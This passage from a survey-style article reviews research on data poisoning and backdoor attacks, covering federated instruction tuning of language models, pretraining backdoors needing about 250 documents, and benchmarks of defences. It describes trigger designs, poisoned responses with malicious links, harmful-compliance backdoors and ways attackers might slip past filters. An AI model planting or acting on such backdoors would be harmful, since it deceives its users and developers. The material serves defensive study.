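- how much closer the message is to the average malicious message than to the average benign one (weight 1.75)
- how many of its features are above a high threshold for malicious messages (1.25)
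- how many near-identical copies it has (0.75)
- what share of its 11 nearest neighbours carry the label "malicious" (0.5)
- how high its loss is under the label "benign" (0.5)

The car flags messages whose total is at least 2.25 standard deviations above average. It relabels those with the highest totals as malicious, up to a set limit, and may discard others. With this defence, attack success stayed low and accuracy on unaltered messages did not fall.

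The scores closely fit this attack, which overwrites features in many messages with the same extreme values. One score counts extreme values and another counts near-copies. An attacker who used more moderate, varied values would lower both scores, but Sagduyu and colleagues did not test this. The threshold also limits how much poison the filter can catch, because at most 1/(1 + 2.25²), or 16.5%, of any set of numbers can be 2.25 or more standard deviations above the average. If a car standardises the scores over its benign-labelled messages, the filter must miss some poisons once they exceed 16.5% of those messages. The tests used only one dataset and a poisoning rate of 10%. A compromised car could also skip the filter, so the defence is useful only against attackers who can tamper with a car's data but not its software.

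Sagduyu and colleagues then treated the choice to attack or defend as a game. Let r_A be the attack's success rate without the defence, r_D its success rate with it, and c_A and c_D the costs of attacking and defending. If attacking costs more than r_A, nobody attacks. If it costs less than r_D, the attacker always attacks, and the defence is worthwhile if it costs less than r_A − r_D. Between these limits, and with a sufficiently cheap defence, both sides do best by choosing at random:

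probability of attack = c_D / (r_A − r_D)
probability of defence = (r_A − c_A) / (r_A − r_D)

For example, suppose the attack succeeds 80% of the time without the filter and 10% with it, attacking lowers the attacker's payoff by 0.3, and using the filter lowers the defender's by 0.14. The attacker then attacks 20% of the time and the defender uses the filter about 71% of the time. If using the filter lowered the defender's payoff by less, attacks would be rarer, because the defender would be willing to use it even when attacks were unlikely.

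The game gives the attacker only one attack, so r_D never rises in response to the defence. An adaptive attacker who got past the filter would raise r_D, and the predicted deterrent effect would shrink or disappear. The model also measures costs on the same scale as success rates, which makes it hard to apply to a real network, where a false message could cause a crash.

### A correct label for a piece of text

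A language model generates text instead of choosing from a short list of classes. In instruction tuning, which trains a model to answer requests, each example consists of an input and a response, and the response serves as the label. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) divides the input into an instruction, a question and sometimes a passage of context. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger to the input and replaces or adds to the response.

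By analogy with images, such an example has a clean label if a reader would accept the response as a proper answer to the input. Most questions have many acceptable answers, so an attacker has more freedom than with a dataset of ten classes. For instance, the attacker could write good answers that recommend the same product whenever a question begins with "Firstly". A reader who checked these examples one at a time would find nothing wrong.

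Most of the tests described below used a cruder method, in which the poisoned response is the correct answer followed by an invitation to click a malicious link. A careful reader would object to the link, so the label is not strictly clean. The trigger can still be quite natural. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) used the word "Firstly" as one of its triggers.

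### Poison spread over honest clients

In the threat model of Zhao and colleagues, the server and all the clients are honest. The attacker publishes poisoned text or contributes it to a crowdsourcing project. Organisations unknowingly collect it as training data and then tune a language model together. To save memory and communication, they train only a small set of added parameters, called an adapter, and send its updates to the server.

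Ten clients tuned two models with seven billion parameters each to answer factual questions. When 10% of the examples were poisoned and spread evenly across the clients, the attack succeeded 93–99.5% of the time. It still succeeded more than 70% of the time when only 2% were poisoned. In another test, only some clients had poisoned examples, which made up 10% of their data. The success rate rose from under 1% with one affected client to over 60% with four.

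Averaging helps this attack because the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction. If each update includes a shift of 0.1 towards the backdoor and random variation of about 1, the shift is hard to see in any single update. Averaging 100 updates keeps the full shift but reduces the random variation to about 0.1. The shift also fades once the model has learned the backdoor, because its loss on the poisoned examples is then low. After that, the affected clients' updates look much like clean ones.

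Krum and FreqFed, a defence that converts updates into frequencies and clusters them, kept the attack's success rate near zero as long as fewer than half of the clients had poisoned data. Above that share, both failed. Both were designed on the assumption that most clients are honest. Every client was honest here, but most had poisoned data, which affected the updates that the defences compare.

If most updates contain some poison, the clients have to filter their examples instead. GraCeFul, the filter that Wu and colleagues developed for central training, works as follows:

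1. Calculate the gradient of the model's output layer for each example separately.
2. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the gradient as a sum of slow and fast waves, and keep only the slowest 1/64 of them.
3. Compress the result to 32 numbers per example and split the examples into two clusters.
4. Discard the smaller cluster.

This resembles activation clustering but uses gradients instead of feature vectors. A backdoor connects many different inputs to one response, which is a simpler rule than ordinary question answering. Wu and colleagues found that it leaves a distinct pattern in the slow waves. When one defender held the whole dataset, the filter found nearly 100% of the poisons. The method assumes that poisons are in the minority. It also always discards one of its two clusters, so it removes examples even from a clean dataset.

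In *ProtegoFed*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested GraCeFul with the data divided among clients. With ten clients and 10% poison, its recall on the WebQA question set was only 47–79%, and the attacks still succeeded 22–92% of the time. The table shows the main tests, which used 25 clients and 10% poison. Each cell gives the range over four attacks, rounded to whole percentages.

| Dataset | Success, no defence | Success, Krum | GraCeFul recall | Success, GraCeFul |
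|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 21–98% | 13–98% | 68–83% | 30–80% |
| FreebaseQA | 48–100% | 13–98% | 100% | 0% |
| CoQA | 97–100% | 96–99% | 72–92% | 1–94% |
| NQ | 99–100% | 19–100% | 82–96% | 1–20% |

In one test on CoQA, GraCeFul found 84% of the 500 poisons. The remaining 80 or so, among 5,000 examples, were evidently enough for the attack to succeed 94% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the loss of recall to the small number of examples each client holds. This can't be the whole explanation, because the filter still found every poison on FreebaseQA, and its recall on WebQA was no lower with 25 clients than with ten. Recall also seems to depend on how clearly the poisons stand out in each dataset.

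ProtegoFed, their own defence, lets clients compare notes before training starts:

1. Each client calculates a gradient for every example, using a small part of the adapter, and converts it into frequencies. It then clusters its examples and sends the server the average of its largest cluster.
2. The server clusters these averages and calculates the centre of the largest group.
3. Each client adds this centre to its own data as an extra point and clusters again. It keeps only the examples in the same cluster as the centre.

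If a client's examples do not separate clearly in the first step, the filter treats them all as clean. The whole procedure took about 13 seconds, or roughly 1% of training time. In the main tests, recall was 92–100% and no attack succeeded. When there was no poison, the filter lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The defence still needs the largest group of averages to come from clean data. In one test, poison dominated the data of 60% of the clients, but half of those clients had one attacker's poison and half had another's. The clean clients, at 40%, were therefore the largest group, and recall was 98.8%. If all the poison had come from one attacker, the poisoned group would probably have been the largest, and clients would have kept the poison and deleted their clean examples. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the defence fails when poison dominates every client's data.

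Clients must also run the filter honestly. When up to 40% of clients sent misleading averages, the honest clients still found at least 99% of their own poisons. But the malicious clients could train on poison, so the server would need a separate filter for their updates. The server also has to see each client's average, which basic secure aggregation would prevent.

The main tests were also limited because all four attacks added the same sentence about a malicious link to the response. They differed only in the trigger, which was a rare word, a sentence, a combination of words or a biblical style of writing. The filter may therefore have relied largely on the repeated response. In the one adaptive test, the attacker paired a single trigger with four different responses, and the filter's recall fell to 62%. However, the backdoor succeeded only 0.75% of the time even without the defence. Zhao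 and colleagues conclude that an attacker cannot easily evade the filter and keep an effective backdoor. One failed attempt is weak evidence for that, and they did not test poisons with varied responses that a reader would accept.

### A constant number of documents

These federated experiments measure poison as a percentage of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked whether an attack's success depends on that percentage. The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, studied pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text.

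The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They also varied the amount of clean data and ran each setup three times, training 72 models in total.

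The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400–900 random tokens. The researchers measured how much the trigger increased the perplexity of the model's output, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was over 200 for every model size, but 100 were not enough for the attack to succeed.

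The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. An earlier study assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the data, which would be 260 million tokens for the largest model. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of one common pretraining dataset.

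Smaller experiments gave similar results for other behaviours. Souly and colleagues continued training a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, success depended mainly on how many poisons the model had seen. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisons required.

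It is unclear whether the pattern holds for models with more than 13 billion parameters, the largest size tested, and more complicated behaviours may require more poison. In the language-switching test, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into a safe assistant, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive.

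If the number of poisons needed does stay constant, a defence specified by poisoning rate gets weaker as datasets grow. For example, the guarantee for spectral signatures, which were developed for classifiers, requires a gap between clean and poisoned examples of about 24 standard deviations when 250 of 25,000 examples are poisoned, and about 775 when 250 of 25 million are. Clustering has a similar problem, since the smaller of two clusters in 25 million examples is unlikely to consist of those 250.

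False alarms also grow with the dataset. Suppose a filter finds all 250 poisons but wrongly flags 1% of clean documents. About half of the flagged documents are poison in a dataset of 25,000, but only about one in 1,000 is in a dataset of 25 million, so checking them by hand becomes impractical.

Partition aggregation, by contrast, offers a guarantee that depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. Covering 250 inserted documents requires a unanimous vote of at least 500 models. If a developer divided the 260 billion tokens for a 13-billion-parameter model among 500 models, each would get 520 million tokens, enough at the same ratio for 26 million parameters. The developer would have to replace the original model with 500 models, each 500 times smaller, and would still need a way to combine their text outputs by vote.

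A simpler filter might have caught the poisons in the main experiment, because long runs of random tokens are easy to recognise, but it would not catch every attack on pretraining. Souly and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Bouaziz and others that teaches a model to give a chosen response to a chosen prompt when neither appears in the training data. Like gradient matching on images, the method optimises other examples to produce this behaviour, so a search for the trigger or the malicious response would find nothing.

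## 2021 to 2026: what broad tests of defences have found

A claim that a defence is "verified against all attacks" can mean that it stopped every published attack, that it stopped attackers who knew how it worked (adaptive attacks), or that someone proved no attack within a stated bound can succeed. Testing on published attacks gives the weakest assurance, because someone may later publish an attack that wasn't tested. Adaptive attacks are a harder test, but they may also fail because the attacker didn't try hard enough. A proof covers even attacks nobody has invented yet, but only within its bound.

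Schwarzschild and colleagues' 2021 benchmark compared attacks under common rules. Two studies from 2025 made similar comparisons of defences, one for backdoors in centrally trained models and one for federated learning.

### A survey of 183 backdoor defences

*SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) examined how researchers had tested 183 backdoor defences, almost all published at nine leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025. It recorded the datasets, networks, attacks and measurements used in each paper.

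Most defences were tested on easy data against a narrow set of old attacks. About 73% of the papers used MNIST or CIFAR-10, and about 20% used ImageNet. The most common attacks were BadNets and Blended, both from 2017. Blended lays a faint second picture over the image. None of the five most common attacks was newer than 2021. Only nine papers measured how well the attacks were hidden, and about 5% reported how long the defence took to run.

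Abad and colleagues report that most papers largely overlooked clean-label attacks, but give no percentage. However, one of the five most common attacks, SIG, adds a faint wave pattern to images of the target class without changing their labels.

Abad and colleagues then ran their own tests of 16 defences, although the paper sometimes gives the number as 15. They used MNIST, CIFAR-100 and the full ImageNet collection, with four network architectures. The five attacks were BadNets; Blended; WaNet, which slightly warps the image; AdvDoor, which uses an adversarial perturbation as its trigger; and Narcissus, the clean-label attack whose trigger strengthens the features of the target class.

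The 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing, excluding those for two of the detectors. At that rate, testing all 183 defences against the same five attacks would take more than five years of computing. A single research group therefore cannot realistically test every defence against every published attack.

The table gives averages on CIFAR-100 for some of the defences. NAD retrains a suspect model with guidance from a cleaner copy. PDB plants the defender's own backdoor to override the attacker's. Trap and Replace draws the backdoor into a part of the network that the defender then replaces.

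| Defence | Attack success, 1% poison | Attack success, 20% poison | Clean accuracy, no poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 63.5% | 95.3% | 69.1% |
| NAD | 33.2% | 25.0% | 68.3% |
| PDB | 36.7% | 20.7% | 71.6% |
| Trap and Replace | 18.1% | 17.5% | 55.3% |
| Meta-Sift | 22.7% | 68.3% | 12.6% |
| AIBD | 0.1% | 23.1% | 3.6% |

AIBD almost eliminated the attacks at the 1% rate, but the resulting models were useless. A low attack success rate therefore means little unless clean accuracy is also reported. Yet fewer than half of the surveyed papers reported clean accuracy, while about 65% of those at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences reported attack success.

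NAD and PDB look worse with 1% poison than with 20%, probably because of Narcissus, a clean-label attack. Such an attack can poison only images of the target class, and each CIFAR-100 class makes up 1% of the dataset. Narcissus can therefore affect the averages at the lower rates but not at 5% or 20%.

In Abad and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results, NAD and PDB reduced the success rate of attacks with simpler triggers to 1% or less, with clean accuracy of 60–70%. No defence did as well against Narcissus. AIBD and Meta-Sift reduced its success rate the most, but clean accuracy fell below 10%. Trap and Replace offered the best compromise, with an attack success rate of about 22% and clean accuracy of about 53%. Outlier filters, such as spectral signatures, often kept accuracy high but left the backdoors working.

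The researchers also tested Neural Cleanse, Unicorn and BAN, three defences that only try to tell whether a model has a backdoor. In tests on ten poisoned models per setup, the defences generally detected successful BadNets and AdvDoor backdoors but missed successful Narcissus ones.

On ImageNet, only Meta-Sift combined low attack success with useful accuracy. Against BadNets, Blended and WaNet, it kept attack success at or below 0.7% and clean accuracy at about 71%. The paper does not report a comparable result for Narcissus. An ImageNet class contains about 0.1% of the images, so even poisoning a whole class did not reach the lowest poisoning rate used for the other attacks. Most of the other defences either left the backdoor working or reduced accuracy too far for the model to be useful. PDB, AIBD and a clustering method did not finish within ten hours.

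It is hard to explain why Meta-Sift succeeded on ImageNet but failed on CIFAR-100, where clean accuracy was 12.6% even without poison. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, which they considered the only fair and realistic choice, but they acknowledged that this probably made several defences look weaker than they are. A defender who tuned Meta-Sift for CIFAR-100 might get a much better result, but in practice they would have to tune it without knowing which attack to expect.

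The researchers also repeated one BadNets test on CIFAR-100 ten times, and the attack success rate varied widely between runs for more than half of the defences. A paper that reports one run per setting can therefore make an unreliable defence look reliable by chance.

The experiments covered only backdoor attacks on images, so they included no targeted attacks such as feature collision and gradient matching. Narcissus was the only clean-label attack tested. The results are good evidence that success on MNIST does not carry over to larger datasets, but weaker evidence about clean-label poisoning as a whole.

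### The federated benchmark

The federated benchmark by Zhang and colleagues tested 15 attacks against 17 defences on two datasets, with two training algorithms and client data that were either similar across clients or non-IID, for a total of 2,040 settings. Clients take a single training step before sending an update to the server in one algorithm, and train for longer in the other, as in federated averaging. Every client took part in every round, so the tests resemble a group of hospitals more than a population of phones.

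The table gives averages on MNIST for the second algorithm. The first pair of figures is accuracy under eight model-poisoning attacks. The second pair is the success rate of seven data-poisoning attacks, some of which also manipulate the update. Each pair gives the result for similar data first, then the result for non-IID data.

| Aggregation rule | Accuracy under model poisoning | Success of data poisoning |
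|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 75.1% / 56.5% | 90.9% / 75.7% |
| Krum | 72.0% / 45.8% | 20.0% / 45.8% |
| Median | 85.9% / 59.7% | 59.4% / 49.7% |
| Bulyan | 65.3% / 45.9% | 19.9% / 58.7% |
| Divide-and-conquer | 97.6% / 74.5% | 58.5% / 55.7% |
| FLAME | 85.9% / 70.9% | 6.3% / 40.3% |
| FLTrust | 93.3% / 90.8% | 21.0% / 13.8% |

Krum and Bulyan have proofs of robustness to arbitrary updates, but they did worse than plain averaging under model poisoning. The proofs assume similar data and limited noise, so this result does not contradict them. Both rules did much better than plain averaging against data poisoning, although they were designed to stop manipulated updates. A defence's intended use is therefore a poor guide to which attacks it will stop.

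FLTrust held up best when clients' data differed. It depends on clean data held by the server, which the benchmark supplied from the same distribution as the clients' data. The result therefore mainly shows the value of trusted data and offers less guidance on defending a server that has none.

The defences ranked similarly against model poisoning on CIFAR-10. Averaged over both algorithms and both kinds of client data, accuracy was 72.0% with FLTrust, 69.8% with divide-and-conquer, 68.8% with the median and 67.4% with FLAME, compared with 57.2% for plain averaging. FoolsGold failed to run because its settings did not suit the dataset. Krum, MultiKrum, Bulyan and FLAME were among the better defences against data poisoning on CIFAR-10.

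Zhang and colleagues scored defences against data poisoning by adding the share of normal accuracy preserved to the share of attacks that failed, so a perfect defence would score 2. In their comparison by algorithm, only FLAME and MultiKrum reached about 1.75. With non-IID data, the best defences scored around 1.6. The researchers concluded that almost no robust defence was available for non-IID data, against either model or data poisoning.

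These averages probably understate the danger, because an attacker can choose which attack to use. For a security claim, the worst result therefore matters more than the average. If a defence stops 14 attacks completely but always fails against a fifteenth, the attacks' average success rate is below 7%, but an attacker who knows about the fifteenth succeeds every time.

Some attacks were also weaker than they could have been. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy under the attack from *A Little Is Enough* was 70.1%, compared with 71.2% without an attack. Zhang and colleagues attribute the small drop to the formula for the size of the shift, which gave values that were too small, and say the attack needs tuning by hand. The original experiments used larger shifts than the formula allows. The attack as run in the benchmark was therefore very easy for a defence to withstand.

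None of the 15 attacks is clean-label. The benchmark omits feature collision, gradient matching, the label-consistent backdoor and Narcissus, all of which a malicious client could run on its own images. It also omits BadSampler, the 2024 attack that chooses harmful batches from unaltered data. The mimic attack comes closest, because malicious clients copy an honest client's update, but it doesn't poison any training examples. MNIST and CIFAR-10 are also small datasets, and Abad and colleagues found that defences look better on such datasets than on ImageNet.

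### A detector that cannot serve both kinds of attack equally well

Abad and colleagues recommend testing defences on varied attacks. Two of those colleagues, Arazzi and Nocera, later did so with their own detector in *LoRA as Oracle* (2026). The paper considers an auditor who has a finished model and a small set of clean images, but no access to the training data, and wants to know which class, if any, a backdoor targets.

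Their method uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap way of adjusting a trained network. The auditor leaves a layer's weights W unchanged and trains a small correction ΔW, which is the product of two thin matrices. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, a correction of rank 8 has about 8,000 adjustable numbers instead of 262,000. The auditor fits one correction towards each class c and calculates

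score(c) = z(cos(W, ΔW)) − z(‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖)

The first term measures how closely the correction's direction matches that of the existing weights, and the second measures the correction's relative size. In both, z is the distance from the median class, scaled by how much the classes vary. If the model has already learned a shortcut to a class, moving it further towards that class should require only a small correction, in a direction close to that of the existing weights. The class with the highest score is therefore the main suspect.

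With 20% of the training data poisoned by dirty-label attacks, the method ranked the right class first in 86.7% of cases, compared with 35.1% for Neural Cleanse. It was less reliable at lower poisoning rates. With 1% poison on CIFAR-10, the classes it selected for repair included the true target only 42% of the time. It also raised a false alarm on a quarter of 48 clean models.

In a single set of measurements, the target class tended to have unusually high alignment under a dirty-label attack but unusually low alignment under Narcissus. Ranking classes from highest to lowest alignment therefore puts the Narcissus target near the bottom.

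One remedy is to rank classes by the absolute value of their alignment scores, which can catch targets with negative scores but can also put a non-target class first. Suppose the target in a Narcissus model scores −1.2 and no other class is further than 0.9 from zero. The target then ranks first, as it should. But if a BadNets target scores +1.8 and a non-target class in the same model scores −2.0, the non-target class ranks above it.

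Arazzi and Nocera tested this change and another variant that ignores the sign of the alignment but still subtracts the size of the correction. Each cell gives how often the true target ranked first, then how often it ranked in the top three.

| Rule | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | Narcissus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86% / 100% | 71% / 71% | 57% / 71% | 0% / 0% |
| Alignment only, ignoring its sign | 29% / 57% | 14% / 71% | 71% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
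| Ignoring the sign, minus size | 43% / 86% | 57% / 71% | 43% / 71% | 50% / 50% |

Ignoring the sign always put the Narcissus target in the top three, but never first. The auditor also could no longer reliably rank the BadNets and Blended targets first. Clean models scored higher on average than backdoored ones, so the auditor could no longer detect whether a backdoor was present.

But the conflict is only partial. Detection of WaNet, which also uses wrong labels, improved from 57% to 71%. The third rule found Narcissus half the time and still gave backdoored models higher scores than clean ones. However, it identified the right class less often than the original for all three dirty-label attacks. The test was also small. The dirty-label percentages are all multiples of one seventh, so each probably comes from only seven models, and the Narcissus test used four architectures.

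Further checks suggested that the Narcissus signal was mostly noise. The target's alignment changed sign depending on how the researchers generated the test images, and averaging the results almost eliminated the signal. A clean model sometimes contained a class more extreme than the real target. These results do not rule out a better detector, but they show why adding one more rule to an existing detector may not be enough.

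Removing the backdoor was easier once the researchers supplied the correct target class. In three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a small correction reduced Narcissus's success rate from about 100% to between 0.2% and 8.7%, and lowered accuracy by two to five percentage points. In a vision transformer, another type of image network, it stopped the attack entirely but lowered accuracy by 14 points.

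When the target was unknown, the method produced a shortlist, tried removing each candidate and selected the one whose removal made the attack fail. The shortlist included the true target for three of the four networks. On the fourth, the attack still succeeded 76% of the time. The researchers could measure whether the attack still worked, but the auditor they describe does not have the trigger and cannot activate the backdoor, so it is unclear how the auditor would know which removal had succeeded.

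### A new detector that leaves clean-label attacks for later

*HalluProbe* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a backdoor detector for vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about images. It builds on the observation that a backdoor that makes a model say "dog" when a trigger is present also makes the model slightly more likely to say "dog" in general. The visible content of a clear photograph usually hides this bias.

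The detector brings it out by making the image hard to see. It adds heavy noise and adjusts the model's score for every possible next word y:

(1 + λ) · score(y, noisy image) − λ · score(y, original image)

With λ = 1, this favours words that become more probable when the model gets little information from the picture. In one example, a model with a backdoor described a skier as a dog in a blue jacket. The detector repeats the procedure for 100 images and collects words that do not appear in a second, more careful description. It flags the model if the two most frequent words' shares of the collected words differ by more than 0.023. If "dog" makes up 8% and the runner-up 3%, the gap is 0.05, so the detector flags the model.

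Across three models and six attacks, detection accuracy was 87.5–97.9%. All six attacks change the text that accompanies the poisoned images, and Guo and colleagues limit their main threat model to such attacks. In an appendix, they suggest that stronger amplification might reveal clean-label poisoning, because the model must still learn to associate the trigger with a target word, but they report no experiment on this. They add that clean-label backdoors are generally weaker but better hidden, and that defences which examine inputs while the model is in use may work better against them.

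The omission is notable because several of the same researchers published CBV, a clean-label backdoor attack on vision-language models, in 2026 and could presumably have tested their detector against it. If a CBV backdoor creates only a weak preference for the target word, the gap between the two most frequent words may stay below the detector's threshold. The high accuracy has so far been shown only for attacks with altered text.

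### Attackers who know the defence

About 58% of the defence papers that Abad and colleagues surveyed considered an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences), and about 77 papers did not. Abad and colleagues also write in their introduction that researchers almost never test defences against attackers who know how the defences work, which is hard to reconcile with 58%. Many of the papers may only discuss an adaptive attacker or test a weak one, which could explain the discrepancy. The 58% doesn't measure how often the defences withstood such attacks.

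Neither of the two large evaluations tests every defence against an attack designed for it. Abad and colleagues used the same five attacks against every defence. The federated benchmark includes an attack by Fang and colleagues that optimises its updates to get past Krum, but it is not adapted to FLAME or FLTrust. A benchmark of adaptive attacks would need a separate attack for each defence, and the results would depend on how much effort went into each attack.

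Arazzi and Nocera tested their detector against an attacker who knows how it identifies the target class. This attacker controls the whole training process and trains the model to hide the measurements that the detector uses. They report that they could not create a backdoor that was both invisible to the detector and impossible to remove. One trigger spread over the full image came close. During removal, its success rate swung between 0% and 100% instead of settling, so the result depended on when the defender stopped. The test was less demanding than one by an independent attacker with full knowledge of the defence, because Arazzi and Nocera designed the attack themselves and their attacker did not know the removal procedure.

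The 2025 taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), by Vassilev and colleagues, describes the design of mitigations as ad hoc and fallible for now, because many machine-learning tasks have no algorithm that has been proven secure. It also criticises the lack of reliable benchmarks, which makes results from different papers hard to compare.

The NIST taxonomy calls targeted poisoning notoriously difficult to defend against and recommends ordinary security measures, such as controlling access to the training data and recording where they came from. It cites evidence that spectral signatures and activation clustering fail against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers. For federated learning, it says that clipping and noise can reduce the effect of model poisoning but usually lower accuracy and do not remove the threat completely. Its advice implies that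 an organisation should not rely on any single defence.

### What a proof covers, and what the lack of one means

Certificates are the only results that cover attacks nobody has tried, including adaptive ones. They exist for both centralised and federated training, but they cover only small attacks. On CIFAR-10, for example, partition aggregation covers far fewer poisons than gradient matching typically uses. No proof can cover attacks of unlimited size, because an attacker who replaces the entire dataset controls what the model learns.

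The lack of a proof is not evidence that a defence will fail, and it doesn't show that a good defence is impossible. Proving impossibility would require a theorem that every defence must fail under given assumptions.

Some theorems of this kind exist for narrower problems. NIST's taxonomy cites a 2021 result by Jagielski and colleagues showing that attacks on one subgroup of the data can be impossible to prevent when the learning algorithm bases its predictions for that subgroup mainly on examples from it. If an attacker supplies most of those examples, the algorithm has little clean data to counteract them.

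The best-known impossibility result for backdoors concerns a different attacker. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies a malicious company that trains a model for a customer, who wants to check the finished model for backdoors.

The first construction uses digital signatures. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but anyone with the matching public key can check. The company adds a component to the model that checks whether one part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the model gives the company's chosen answer. Otherwise, it behaves normally. A customer who can only submit inputs and see the answers would have to forge a signature to find a case where the model misbehaves, which is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure. A customer who can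 read the model's parameters might still find the added component.

The second construction hides the backdoor even from a customer who sees all the parameters and the training data. It applies to a simpler type of model, whose first layer is a set of random numbers that stay fixed during training. The malicious company draws these numbers from a distribution that looks normal but has a hidden pattern in one secret direction, whereas an honest company would use a true normal distribution. It then trains the rest of the model honestly on the customer's data. A small change to the input along the secret direction can change the model's answer. To tell the two distributions apart, the customer would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

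These results rule out a universal detector for that setting if the cryptographic assumptions hold. They do not show that clean-label poisoning is undetectable, because a data poisoner can influence some of the training examples but does not choose the architecture or the random numbers. A developer who trains the model and draws the random numbers independently prevents the second attack, even if they cannot detect it in someone else's model.

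The same distinction applies to federated learning. A malicious client can send a harmful update, but the server normally chooses the architecture, the starting parameters and the aggregation rule. A malicious server would be much more like the company in Goldwasser and colleagues' paper. Their theorems therefore cannot explain why the median or FLAME fails against a malicious client.

Undetectable backdoors matter more to anyone who downloads a finished model. Nearly 60% of the defences in Abad and colleagues' survey work after training, and many of them examine a model that someone else may have trained. A supplier's model with an undetectable backdoor could pass every such inspection. According to NIST's taxonomy, if attacks of this kind prove practical, the remaining protection is to control who has access to the model and to vet outside suppliers.
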